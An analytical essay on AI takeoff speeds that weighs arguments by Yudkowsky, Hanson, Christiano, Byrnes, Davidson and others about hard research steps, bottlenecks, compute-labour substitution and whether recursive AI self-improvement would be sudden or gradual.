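Yudkowsky had been making this argument since at least 1998, when he debated it with the economist Robin Hanson on a mailing list. In *Re: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), he predicted a series of "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", because each gain in intelligence either produces enough further improvement to sustain the process or does not. A few weeks later, in *Re: AI big wins* (1998), he compared the AI to a climber whose arms grow longer with each rung of a ladder. The growth tails off if the climber stays on the same rung.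 A climber who can't reach the next rung after a few tries will probably never reach it alone, and has to wait for a boost from a person.

Hanson expected much smoother progress. He argued that an AI would try its easiest and most promising ideas first, so the remaining ideas would get harder as the AI got faster. Yudkowsky replied that a more intelligent AI would come up with a new list of ideas, and would get stuck only if its last improvement had been too small to produce one.

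Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, also concluded that most progress in AI came from many small insights rather than a few big ones. He reasoned that if a few big insights accounted for most of the progress, somebody could write them on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at programming AI as an expert, which was far from true.

The example supports Yudkowsky on the shape of progress, since even a single hard step produces a rush, then a plateau, then perhaps another rush. But it gives no reason for the plateau to be permanent. An AI system facing a step that would take 100,000 years at its starting speed is now doing research 1,024 times as fast, and will finish in 98 years. Yudkowsky's climber is stuck for good because the next rung is out of reach. Some discoveries may be like this, if they need an idea that the researcher is unable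 to have, but others only need a long search. *Why AI may not foom*, an essay that argues for smoother progress, suggests that an AI without the right insight would probably fall back on a slower, more exhaustive search and keep making some progress.

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky wrote that a middle ground of slow, steady self-improvement is unlikely because it would require "an exactly right law of diminishing returns". One commenter called this a false dichotomy, since the growth rate in Yudkowsky's equation could take any value. Yudkowsky explained in the same discussion that he was talking about human timescales, on which the AI would seem either stuck or too fast to follow.

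Whether the middle ground is narrow depends on how likely a hard step is to take, say, between a month and a century. After the ten easy steps, a step takes that long if its difficulty is between about 85 and about 102,000, a factor of 1,200. If its difficulty could be anything from one to a billion, with each order of magnitude equally likely, the chance of it falling in that range is about one in three, so the middle ground is hardly narrow. The chance would be much smaller if the possible difficulties covered a hundred orders of magnitude, but it's hard to see what evidence could support such a range.

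### Are the largest gains behind us?

A hard step may also bring a very large gain. To consider whether the most important steps of this kind have already happened, Yudkowsky asks why people are so much more capable than chimpanzees when human brains are only about four times as large. If improvements in brain design explain the rest of the difference, further improvements might put AI as far above people as people are above chimpanzees.

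But people may owe most of their advantage to a few gains that happen only once. Language let them accumulate knowledge across generations, and they became able to think about abstract subjects such as algebra. If these were the gains that mattered, a better mind cannot repeat them, and there is no reason to expect another leap of the same size.

Yudkowsky replies that people may have only just crossed the first threshold, because they cannot copy a skill from one brain to another. AI could make thousands of copies of an Einstein who share their thoughts directly. A sceptic could answer that going from no shared knowledge to a little may matter much more than going from a little to a lot. Yudkowsky counters that the printing press only improved the sharing of knowledge, yet seems to have brought larger returns than speech or writing. He finds the argument about abstract thought even weaker,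 because many people try to learn linear algebra and fail, which suggests to him that there is room above the human level.

He concludes that every gain is in some sense a one-time gain, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice. He also thinks it would be strange if a species as young as ours had already found all the large gains. That seems right, but it leaves open how much research the next large gain will take. He admits that growth records alone can hardly settle the matter.

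The effect on the loop depends on where the remaining hard steps are. Suppose the hard step in the example makes research 1,000 times as fast, instead of twice as fast. If people have already taken it, it can't stall the loop, but it can't speed it up any further either. If it comes after the ten easy steps, progress stalls for a year, and then research becomes a million times as fast as at the start. If it comes before them, the loop stalls for a thousand years before reaching the easy steps.

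An explosion doesn't require any thresholds, though. In the 1998 debate, Hanson imagined an AI whose ideas each either fail or bring a 10% improvement. Suppose each improvement needs one year of work at the original research speed. Ten of them would take 6.8 years and make research 2.6 times as fast, so the hard step, which needs 1,000 years of work at the original speed, would still take 386 years. But 73 of them would take 11 years and make research a thousand times as fast. If each improvement needed 10% more work than the last, as Hanson's argument suggests it might, each would take a year and all 73 would take 73 years.

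### The case that improvements dry up

Hanson's argument leads to a more pessimistic view, in which improvements stop paying for themselves even though no single step stops the loop. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the example of a manufacturer that spends $10 million a year on making its products and pays $5 million to develop a process that is 3% more efficient. The new process saves $300,000 a year, so the company needs over 16 years to recover its money and can hardly use the savings to fund ever more research. Teachers teach future teachers, and chips run the software that engineers use to design chips, but neither loop has led to runaway growth. Like the Xerox photocopier, though, better teachers and chips speed up only part of the work on their successors, so they are weaker evidence about a loop in which AI does all the research.

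*Why AI may not foom* uses the same threshold as Eth and Davidson: growth slows down if each doubling of software quality takes more than twice as much effort as the one before. A step that takes 1,000 units of effort after ten doublings is within that threshold, because if effort had doubled at every step from the start, the eleventh would have taken 1,024. Even if every later step also took 1,000, infinitely many of them would take less than two more years. A steady fourfold rise slows progress more than the jump to 1,000 does. If each later step takes four times as much effort as the last, the first takes about a year, the next takes two, and the ones after that take four, eight and sixteen. Those five steps take 30 years, and the pace keeps falling.

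Improvements can also run out. A commenter on *Why AI may not foom* notes that a program that is already 25% efficient can double its efficiency only twice. In the example, research would then be only four times as fast, so the step that takes 1,000 years at the original speed would still take 250. Standard growth models assume that there is no such limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that diminishing returns alone cannot halt progress in these models, but only because the equation is a simple power law.

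Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, connects drying up with hard steps. He compares how much each improvement in AI boosts further research with how quickly research gets harder. Improvements amplify each other as long as the ratio of the two is above 1, like the reproduction number of a disease. Within one approach to AI, research gets harder as the approach nears its limit. In his illustrative scenario, the same research achieves a quarter as much halfway to the limit as it did at the start, and 4% as much four fifths of the way there. The ratio eventually falls below 1, and the acceleration ends until somebody finds a new approach with a higher limit.

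Finding the new approach could be a very hard step, and how long it takes would depend on how much faster research had become under the old one. In Burtsev's model, extra researchers or chips make progress faster but don't change the ratio that determines whether it accelerates, so spending more would not restart an explosion that had died out.

### Ways round a hard step

The example assumes that the AI systems take the steps in a fixed order, but real researchers who are stuck on one step can often work on something else. Yudkowsky makes this point by comparing an AI with a nuclear reactor. A control rod slows the reaction because uranium doesn't try to push it out, whereas an intelligent system looks for ways around whatever is holding it back.

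An AI stuck at a hard step could, for instance, work on a different kind of improvement. In the 1998 debate, Yudkowsky described an AI that improves its intelligence until it gets stuck, then optimises its code until it gets stuck there, and then returns to its intelligence. It stops only when it can't improve either one and can't design better chips.

Easy steps on another ladder could shorten the delay a great deal. Suppose the laboratory faces the step of difficulty 100,000, which would take 98 years at its current speed, but has five more easy steps available on another ladder. It could complete all five in less than a day. Research would then be 32 times faster, and the hard step would take about three years.

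However, the gains on the other ladder have to speed up work on the hard step, and they may not. In an example from Yudkowsky, every meal needs a hot dog and a bun. Each bun takes one unit of work, while the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, and so on, so nine meals take 9 + 45 = 54 units. A machine that makes buns without any work saves nine units, but the tenth hot dog takes ten, so 54 units still make only nine meals.

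A laboratory can also look for another route to the same gain. Suppose that after the ten easy steps, two routes could each produce the next improvement. One takes 100,000 units of work and the other 1,000, but nobody knows which. If the laboratory puts everyone on one route, it finishes in either 98 years or one. If it divides them equally, and the work splits without loss, it finishes in two. With ten possible routes, of which only one takes 1,000 units, dividing everyone equally would take about ten years. That is still much faster than putting everyone on any of the other nine, provided the easier route exists and somebody has thought of it.

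The game of Go is a real example. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the strongest Go programs relied on hand-coded knowledge, and some of them played no better on a faster computer, according to *The Curve of Capability*. Programmers then turned to Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many possible games from it and could make good use of extra computation. Changing methods got them past the plateau, but it took them years to find the new method.

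### Steps that must follow one another

Adding researchers cannot speed up some work. Yudkowsky points out that nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, because one discovery builds on another. He also notes that Intel could have afforded to hire twice as many researchers, but did not try to produce new generations of chips twice as fast by doing so. Presumably the company expected its best future ideas to depend on discoveries it had not yet made.

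It therefore matters whether a research speed of 1,024 comes from having more researchers or faster ones. Suppose that 100 of the hard step's 1,000 years of work have to happen in sequence, while any number of researchers can share the other 900.

| How research became 1,024 times as fast | Sequential work | Shared work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 times as many researchers, each at the original speed | 100 years | 0.9 years | 101 years |
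| 32 times as many researchers, each 32 times as fast | 3.1 years | 0.9 years | 4.0 years |
| The same number of researchers, each 1,024 times as fast | 0.1 years | 0.9 years | 1.0 year |

The middle row is close to Davidson and Houlden's assumption about the first fully automated researchers. If a laboratory used an efficiency gain only to run more copies, it would barely speed up the sequential part.

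Faster thinking shortens the sequence only if the sequence consists of thinking. If it includes training runs, each run has to finish before the next can start. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time needed to complete the feedback loop once the "generation time", and argues that it almost certainly has a minimum. If no step could take less than three months, the ten easy steps in the example would take 3.5 years instead of 2.0. A hard step that needed forty three-month training runs in a row would take at least ten years, even if the speed-up already gained far exceeded the step's difficulty.

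Burtsev finds the same kind of limit in his model. If the reproduction number is 2 and a new generation of AI takes six months to develop, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months, no matter how much research the laboratory does in between.

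## Why most time is spent at bottlenecks, and what follows from it

Until AI takes over AI research, people work through every hard step at roughly their ordinary speed, so one hard step can take up most of a field's history. For example, if a civilisation climbs ten steps of the efficiency ladder in a century and nine of them take a year each, it spends the other 91 years on the one hard step.

People in the middle of the 91 years might conclude that progress has become hard in general, though they might be only a few years away from a run of easy gains. Whether they should expect continued difficulty or easy gains depends mostly on the order of the easy and hard steps.

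### The step in progress at a random moment

The average step in this example lasts ten years. The step in progress at a random moment lasts much longer on average, because a long step covers more moments than a short one. An observer who arrives at random has a 91% chance of landing in the 91-year step and a 9% chance of landing in a one-year step:

0.91 × 91 + 0.09 × 1 = 82.9 years

Dividing the sum of the squared lengths by the total length gives the same figure: (9 × 1² + 91²) ÷ 100 = 82.9. Statisticians call this effect length-biased sampling. For example, if buses come every ten minutes on average but tend to bunch together, most passengers arrive at the stop during one of the long gaps.

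On average, the observer arrives halfway through the current step, so the civilisation needs about 41 more years to finish it. Someone who knew only that the average step lasts ten years would guess five years.

The effect is large only if the steps are very unequal. In general, the step in progress at a random moment has an average length of

average step + (variance of the steps ÷ average step)

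In the example, the variance is 729, which adds 72.9 years to the average of ten. If five steps took 5 years each and the other five took 15, the average would still be ten years, but the step in progress at a random moment would last only 12.5 years on average.

The calculation also assumes that the observer arrives at a random time, but people are more likely to write about AI when it is improving quickly, which is when the steps are easy. Measurements of progress are better evidence than the calculation. The training efficiency of language models has recently been rising fast, so they are clearly not on a plateau. The calculation is more relevant to an approach that nobody has yet got to work, because there is no progress to measure.

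### From a plateau to a burst

Length-biased sampling leads to an argument that a plateau is a reason to expect fast progress soon:

1. Steps differ greatly in difficulty.
2. A civilisation therefore spends most of its time at hard steps, and an observer is probably at one.
3. Most steps are easy.
4. A run of easy steps will therefore probably follow once the civilisation has finished the hard one.

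Suppose that a tenth of all steps are hard, that they come in random order and that there are very many of them. The step after a hard one then has a 90% chance of being easy, and on average nine easy steps come before the next hard one. If each easy step doubles efficiency, nine of them bring a 512-fold gain in nine years, after a wait of 91 years. A few very long runs pull up the average, and the median run is six steps, which brings a 64-fold gain. These bursts don't require a feedback loop, because the easy steps would come just as quickly if people did all the research.

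The fourth statement follows from the other three only with an assumption about the order of the steps. If researchers always take the easiest gains first, the 91-year step comes last of the ten, and the eleventh takes even longer. An observer would still find the civilisation at the hard step in 91% of cases, but would be wrong to expect a burst of progress afterwards.

Neither order is very realistic. Researchers can't rank all the possible gains by difficulty in advance, so some easy ones will come late. But if a field spends 91 years on one problem, its researchers have plenty of time to try other things, and they will probably find most of the easy gains that don't require solving that problem. The gains that remain afterwards are mainly those that depend on the solution.

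Suppose each of the nine easy gains has a one-in-three chance of needing the hard step first. On average, researchers find six of them before the hard step, which leaves three for the burst. Those three raise efficiency eightfold, compared with 512-fold if all nine had been blocked. The size of the burst therefore depends more on how many easy steps the hard step blocks than on how many there are in total.

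### The last missing insight

Bostrom considered an extreme case in which one missing discovery holds up nearly everything else. As Katja Grace summarises it in *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 post for an online group reading his book, improving AI's algorithms might turn out to be very easy if people found a single last key insight when much else was already in place. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a similar possibility, in which one insight turns AI systems from "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into "true intelligence" and takes them straight from far below human level to human level.

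Bostrom also pointed to resources that a new AI system could start using immediately. It could read the whole internet quickly and learn a great deal from it, and its developers could make it much more powerful by buying more hardware.

A commenter in the reading group doubted that these resources would still be unused. An AI system that can read very fast would probably have read most of the internet while learning to read, when it was still fairly stupid. If hardware is cheap and useful, developers will already be using a lot of it. Language models have fit this argument so far, since developers trained them on much of the internet, with enormous numbers of chips, long before the models could do research.

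Another participant suggested an exception in which weaker systems might be unable to use such resources at all, because the right algorithm is so different from its predecessors that it does nothing useful until it is complete. The participant admitted that someone would still have to explain why the algorithm starts working so suddenly.

One comment in the reading group called the missing-insight case conceivable, but noted that key insights rarely seem to arrive last on a large scale, and that people could make the same argument about any project. That is a good reason to give the case a low probability, but not to dismiss it, because a field with a missing insight looks much like a field that is simply hard.

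A sudden change can also happen without any new insight. Bostrom described a system whose performance depends on whichever of two parts is better. Suppose one part starts with a score of 100 and improves by 10% a year, while the other starts at 1 and doubles every year. The system's score grows by 10% a year for almost eight years, until the second part overtakes the first. After that, it doubles every year. The second part had been doubling all along, so anyone who had measured it separately could have predicted the change.

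### Christiano's case for continuous progress

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case against sudden jumps in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which revisits some of Hanson's arguments and adds new ones, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated the essay, and Yudkowsky replied to it section by section.

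Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world almost as much. He turns this into a prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be extremely fast by ordinary standards.

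One of his reasons is that technologies have seldom depended on a "secret sauce", and that AI applications in particular have owed relatively little to key insights. Another is that developers want useful systems, so if the ability to learn any subject is very valuable, they will accept a slow, expensive version as soon as they can get one and then make it cheaper. On this view, a large gain would usually arrive in smaller steps rather than all at once after 91 years.

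Yudkowsky's main counterexample is again the difference between chimpanzees and people. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but less than a tenth of the human impact on the environment. Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for reproducing, never for building technology. An ability that isn't being selected for can change abruptly, he argues, but AI developers constantly select for usefulness. Yudkowsky accepts that the two processes differ, but he thinks human evolution still shows that some small changes to a brain's design have very large effects, because a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain made people capable of nuclear physics and building spaceships.

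He also denies that an AI with 19 of 20 critical insights would have 95% of the ability. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first aeroplane weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, did far better than specialists expected by combining many pieces, most of which had appeared elsewhere.

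These examples show that steady technical progress can produce a jump in results, but not how often it does, and Christiano's claim is about what usually happens. AlphaFold 2 is also an odd example of a missing insight, since the jump seems to have come from combining many parts well.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about self-improvement. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replies that feedback loops have thresholds. He gives the example of a nuclear reactor, where a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 is very different from one of 1.001. At 0.999, each neutron leads to a total of 1,000 neutrons before the chain dies out, whereas at 1.001 the number keeps growing.

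In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky describes how this happened in the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942. The physicist Enrico Fermi had a control rod pulled out a little at a time. After each pull but the last, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. After the last pull, the multiplication factor was only 1.0006, but the count kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until Fermi's team shut the reactor down.

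As in Burtsev's model, the speed of change after the threshold depends on how long each round of the loop takes. The Chicago reactor's output doubled every two minutes only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. Without that delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same factor. If each round of AI improvement took three months, a factor of 1.001 would produce a doubling about every 173 years. For AI to change suddenly, the factor would have to rise well above 1 within a few rounds, and crossing a threshold doesn't by itself cause that.

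In a conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano said he expects that when AI takes over its own improvement, it will at first progress on the same timescale as people did just before. If people were doubling efficiency every year, AI would start by doubling it about every year too. This would still allow an intelligence explosion later, but AI systems that took over a field during a plateau would at first progress as slowly as people had.

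### What would slow a new approach down?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects almost the opposite of what Christiano does. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that language models will never become superintelligent, but that a different, undiscovered approach will. He calls the missing piece a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His evidence is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain, which he describes as a mostly uniform learning algorithm that works very well and nobody understands.

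Byrnes expects that once a system of the new kind does anything impressive, people will need only 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most two calendar years, to make it superintelligent. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario by other researchers in which crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years. His forecast doesn't require the AI to improve itself. In terms of Bostrom's fraction, the difficulty falls so far that progress becomes very fast even if research effort stays the same.

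This is a strong version of the burst argument, in which research spends decades at one hard step and then meets almost nothing but easy ones. One objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable idea. Byrnes concedes that breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but lists some inventions that could have come much earlier, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat from 2025. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. He says a proof may be hard to find even if it turns out to be elegant.

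Byrnes is right that a famous problem can have a solution even after much work has failed to find it. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, more than 350 years after Fermat stated it. But Byrnes also predicted that language models would be no more important to finding the new approach than earlier research tools, such as search engines and programming libraries. That is harder to believe now that AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation work about three times as many hours as the people do, although people still set the priorities. If AI systems find the new approach, the hard step may end sooner than human progress would suggest.

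For almost any source of improvement, such as more copies or faster thinking, Christiano can say that developers will have used it before AI reaches human level. Byrnes replies that this can't be true of every source, because then nothing would be left to slow progress down. A smooth takeoff needs some limit that takes a long time to remove, and that lets the new AI do impressive things but keeps it from becoming superintelligent even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. Byrnes can't think of a limit that meets these conditions.

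One possible bottleneck is inefficiency. The first working version of a new approach might need a thousand times as much computation as a brain to learn the same things. It could still do impressive work on a very large cluster of chips, but developers would then need years to make it efficient enough or to build enough chips to compensate. They might also combine the early version with language models, which would make its first effects look like a continuation of the existing trend.

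The history of language models makes this plausible. Their basic design fits in a short guide, but making them as capable as they are now took many years of research. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to be different. In a July 2026 note, he attributes the long series of gains in language models to their dependence on data and computation.

Human evolution offers some support to both sides. Evolution can only keep changes that are useful at the time, or at least harmless, so it probably built the brain out of many parts that each helped a little. If so, an AI with half of those parts should already be good at something. But people who copy a finished design don't have to add the parts in the order they evolved. Someone who copies a steam engine piece by piece may have a machine that does nothing until the last piece is in place, even though the engine's inventors developed it gradually from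 cruder engines that ran.

Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years also depends on when he starts counting. He starts when the new approach can do impressive things that language models can't, and he agrees that getting that far takes most of the work. As language models improve, that starting point moves closer to superintelligence, so more of the work is done before he starts counting. His estimate could therefore be right even if the new approach improved quite gradually, with most of the improvement happening while few people were paying attention.

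### Why a record of success hides hard steps

People usually judge how hard future steps will be by how long past steps took. This judgment can be badly wrong if they see only cases in which every step succeeded.

The physicist Brandon Carter noticed the problem in 1983, while thinking about the evolution of intelligent life. Intelligent life took more than four billion years to evolve on Earth, a large part of the time for which the planet will be habitable. Carter saw no reason why the typical time needed should be close to the lifetime of a star. He suggested that it is usually far longer, so almost every planet becomes uninhabitable before intelligence evolves. On the few planets where intelligence does evolve, it tends to appear late, and only those planets have observers who can study how long it took.

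Hanson later explained the consequence with an example. Someone has one hour to open five combination locks by trial and error, one after another. The first lock has one dial, and each later lock has one more than the last, which makes it ten times as hard to open. About one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. The table shows the average times in minutes.

| Lock | Usual time | Time in attempts that open all five within an hour |
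|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 60 | 12 |
| 4 | 600 | 14 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 14 |
| Time left over | – | 14 |

The fifth lock is ten times as hard as the fourth, but people who succeed spend the same average time on both. On a lock that usually takes 6,000 minutes, the chance of success is about one in 6,000 in the first minute and nearly the same in the last, so successes are spread evenly over the time available. If the lock were ten times harder, the chance would be a tenth as high in every minute. Fewer people would succeed, but they would take just as long on average.

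If a planet completes *n* very hard steps before a deadline, each step takes on average 1/(*n* + 1) of the available time, and the same amount is left over at the end. The record shows which steps were easy, because those are short, but it is almost no evidence of whether a hard step would typically take ten times or a million times the available time.

In his argument from human evolution, Yudkowsky points out that getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus*, an earlier relative, to *Homo erectus*. Very hard steps would also look evenly spaced to those who got through them, so the spacing alone doesn't show that intelligence was easy to improve. But five very hard steps in a habitable period of about five billion years would take more than 800 million years each on average, and the two steps in Yudkowsky's example took roughly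 two million years each. They were therefore probably not hard in Carter's sense, so this objection doesn't refute his argument.

The model applies less well to technology because engineers can study technologies that have not yet succeeded, such as commercial fusion power, whereas nobody can observe a planet's history from the inside unless intelligence evolved there. The selection bias returns if we study only successes. A history of ten technologies that reached the market within fifty years will make hard steps look shorter than they usually are, because it leaves out the technologies that have not yet reached the market.

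Research also differs from picking locks in that the chance of success tends to rise over time, as researchers learn from failure, build better tools and attract more colleagues. A lock-picker's chance of succeeding in the next minute hardly rises, even after half an hour of failure. The length of a completed step is therefore better evidence of its difficulty in research than in Carter's model.

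The pace of past steps in AI is a good guide to the next one only if those steps are a fair sample. The field has produced a big new idea every few years, but it may be one of the few in which several very hard steps happened to go quickly. If so, the next step could take far longer, just as somebody who has opened the fourth lock in 14 minutes should still expect to spend 100 hours on the fifth.

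### What a long wait says about the rest of it

A field that has been stuck for a long time would be due for a breakthrough if every hard step took about the same time. In the century described at the start, people who know that the step they are on takes 91 years, and have spent 60 years on it, have 31 years left.

People don't usually know in advance how long a step will take, so time spent waiting can raise their estimate of the time remaining. At the start of a step, they would give it a one-in-ten chance of being hard and expect it to take ten years on average. If they haven't finished after a year and a day, they know the step is hard, and the expected remaining wait jumps to about 90 years.

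When the range of possible difficulties is wider, people keep learning about how hard a step is as they wait. The table compares two cases. In the first, people know that a breakthrough is equally likely every year and takes ten years on average. In the second, difficulty has a heavy tail, meaning that extremely hard steps are rare but not negligible. Here the chance that a step takes longer than *t* years is proportional to 1/*t*.

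| Years waited so far | Median further wait, constant known chance | Median further wait, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 years | 1 year |
| 10 | 6.9 years | 10 years |
| 50 | 6.9 years | 50 years |

With the heavy tail, people who have already waited longer should expect a longer remaining wait. After 50 years, they have an even chance of waiting at least another 50 and a one-in-ten chance of waiting at least another 450.

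The heavy-tailed rule applies more naturally to research effort than to years, which makes it less discouraging for a feedback loop that reaches an old problem. Suppose 10,000 researchers have worked on a problem for 50 years, for a total of 500,000 researcher-years. The rule gives an even chance that another 500,000 will be enough. A million AI systems, each as good as one of those researchers, could supply that in six months if they could divide the work without loss. After four and a half years, they would have raised the total effort tenfold, and the chance of success would be 90%.

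The answer depends a lot on the shape of the distribution's tail, which nobody knows for an unsolved problem. Suppose instead that the total effort needed could be up to 100,000 times what people have already put in, with each order of magnitude equally likely. Putting in ten times as much effort in total as people have so far would then give only a one-in-five chance of solving the problem.

A long wait also makes it more likely that the problem has no solution. Suppose people initially think that a step has a 10% chance of being impossible, and that if it is possible, it takes at least a year and follows the heavy-tailed rule. If the step were still unfinished after 50 years, the chance that it is impossible would have risen to about 85%, because only one in fifty possible steps would take that long. The human brain is strong evidence against this worry for any step up to its own level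 of efficiency, because it proves that a solution exists, but there is no such proof for steps beyond that level.

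## Shortages of compute, data and time as a different kind of bottleneck

Enough thinking will get a laboratory past a hard step if a solution exists. The example with ten easy steps, in which faster research cut a thousand-year problem to about a year, assumed that every part of the work speeds up equally. But much of AI research isn't thinking. Researchers also need chips for experiments, data to train models on, and months to train large models. A shortage of any of these is an input bottleneck, and researchers who thought a thousand times faster would still spend most of their time waiting for it to ease.

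### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program will run if only part of it speeds up. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *S* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/*S*)

Suppose a tenth of research time goes to work that AI can't speed up. Making the rest 10 times as fast would make research as a whole 5.3 times as fast, and making it 100 times as fast would make research 9.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI couldn't make research more than 10 times as fast, because the remaining tenth would still take as long as before.

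The limit holds only while AI can't do that last tenth of the work. If AI took over half of it, the limit would rise from ten times to twenty. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because AI wrote most of it, and human code review became a new bottleneck. The company now also has an AI reviewer read every proposed change. It estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website.

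A laboratory can't delegate its need for chips in the same way. If its stock is fixed, it can only use its chips more efficiently.

### Replacing computation with thought

Researchers can partly make up for a lack of chips by planning experiments more carefully, testing ideas on smaller models and stopping failing runs early. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is 2 and computation becomes 10% cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use roughly 20% more computation per employee. Here σ measures how easily research labour and computation can replace each other, whereas Tadepalli's σ measured how easily one research task can replace another.

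The usual formula, with equal weight on the two inputs, is

research speed = (½*C*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

*C* is computation for experiments and *L* is research labour, and both start at 1. When σ is 1, research speed is the square root of *C* × *L*. The table keeps *C* fixed and shows research speed, as a multiple of its starting value, for increasing values of *L*.

| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
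|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |

If labour substitutes easily for compute, as in the top row, a huge automated workforce makes research enormously faster on the same chips, but if it substitutes poorly, as in the bottom row, ten thousand times the labour only doubles the speed. The bottom row matches Amdahl's law for a laboratory that spends half its time on work that can't be sped up. Whenever the elasticity of substitution is below 1, there is a speed that no amount of labour can exceed.

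### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for years between 2014 and 2024, which gave 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and σ measures how strongly the companies responded by using more of it per employee.

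In their baseline model, σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and computation are strong substitutes. Their alternative model uses the number of experiments instead of raw computation, and assumes that the size of a useful experiment must grow in proportion to the company's largest training runs. In this model, σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

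The result reverses because raw computation became cheaper while frontier-scale experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of computation falls to a tenth, the largest training runs become 1,000 times as big, and a company uses 1,000 times as much computation per researcher. The company has responded to a tenfold cut in the price of computation by buying 1,000 times as much, so σ measured in computation is 3. But each frontier-scale experiment now needs 1,000 times the computation at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much. The company still runs as many of these experiments per researcher as before, so σ measured in experiments is zero.

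The data are too weak to settle which model is right. Nobody outside the companies knows how much computation they used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume that it was always a third of what they used for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of frontier-scale experiments that a company could run never changes, so the data can't show whether companies ran fewer as the cost rose. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The baseline result is also uncertain, since a different way of calculating the price of computation lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

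The condition for a software intelligence explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the ordinary condition on the returns to research applies. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is stricter, because labour accounts for only part of research progress. If σ is below 1, research effort has a maximum, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

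More efficient algorithms don't help in the alternative model. Chan and colleagues point out that these algorithms make experiments and the largest training runs more efficient in the same proportion. If a laboratory uses a doubling of efficiency to train a more advanced AI model, it also needs more advanced experiments, so it can't run any more of them than before. A laboratory could avoid this for a while by not making its largest AI models more advanced, and instead using each efficiency gain to run more experiments or more copies of its automated researchers.

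### Davidson's replies

Before Whitfill and Wu's paper, people debating this had to borrow estimates of σ from other industries. Epoch AI researchers cited an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which would limit AI research to about six times its present speed if both inputs have equal weight. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the true limit is probably much higher.

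Davidson says factory studies are a poor guide because the ratio of labour to capital in them typically varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would increase research labour by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, rather than its median one. Their median guess was six times. Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, because companies need time to reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research within weeks.

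These are good reasons to distrust the 0.7, but they don't supply a better number, so Davidson relies on judgement. He finds it implausible that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress by less than a factor of ten, given how much they could do with small experiments, better designs and more efficient code. He accepts that a sceptic could still believe in a low limit on the speed-up, and nobody has observed such researchers.

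Davidson argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, researchers can use the same chips to run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. In Whitfill and Wu's alternative model, however, only experiments near the size of the largest training runs count. Davidson replies that researchers may learn to extrapolate from smaller ones. He adds that over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run therefore fell, yet algorithms kept improving.

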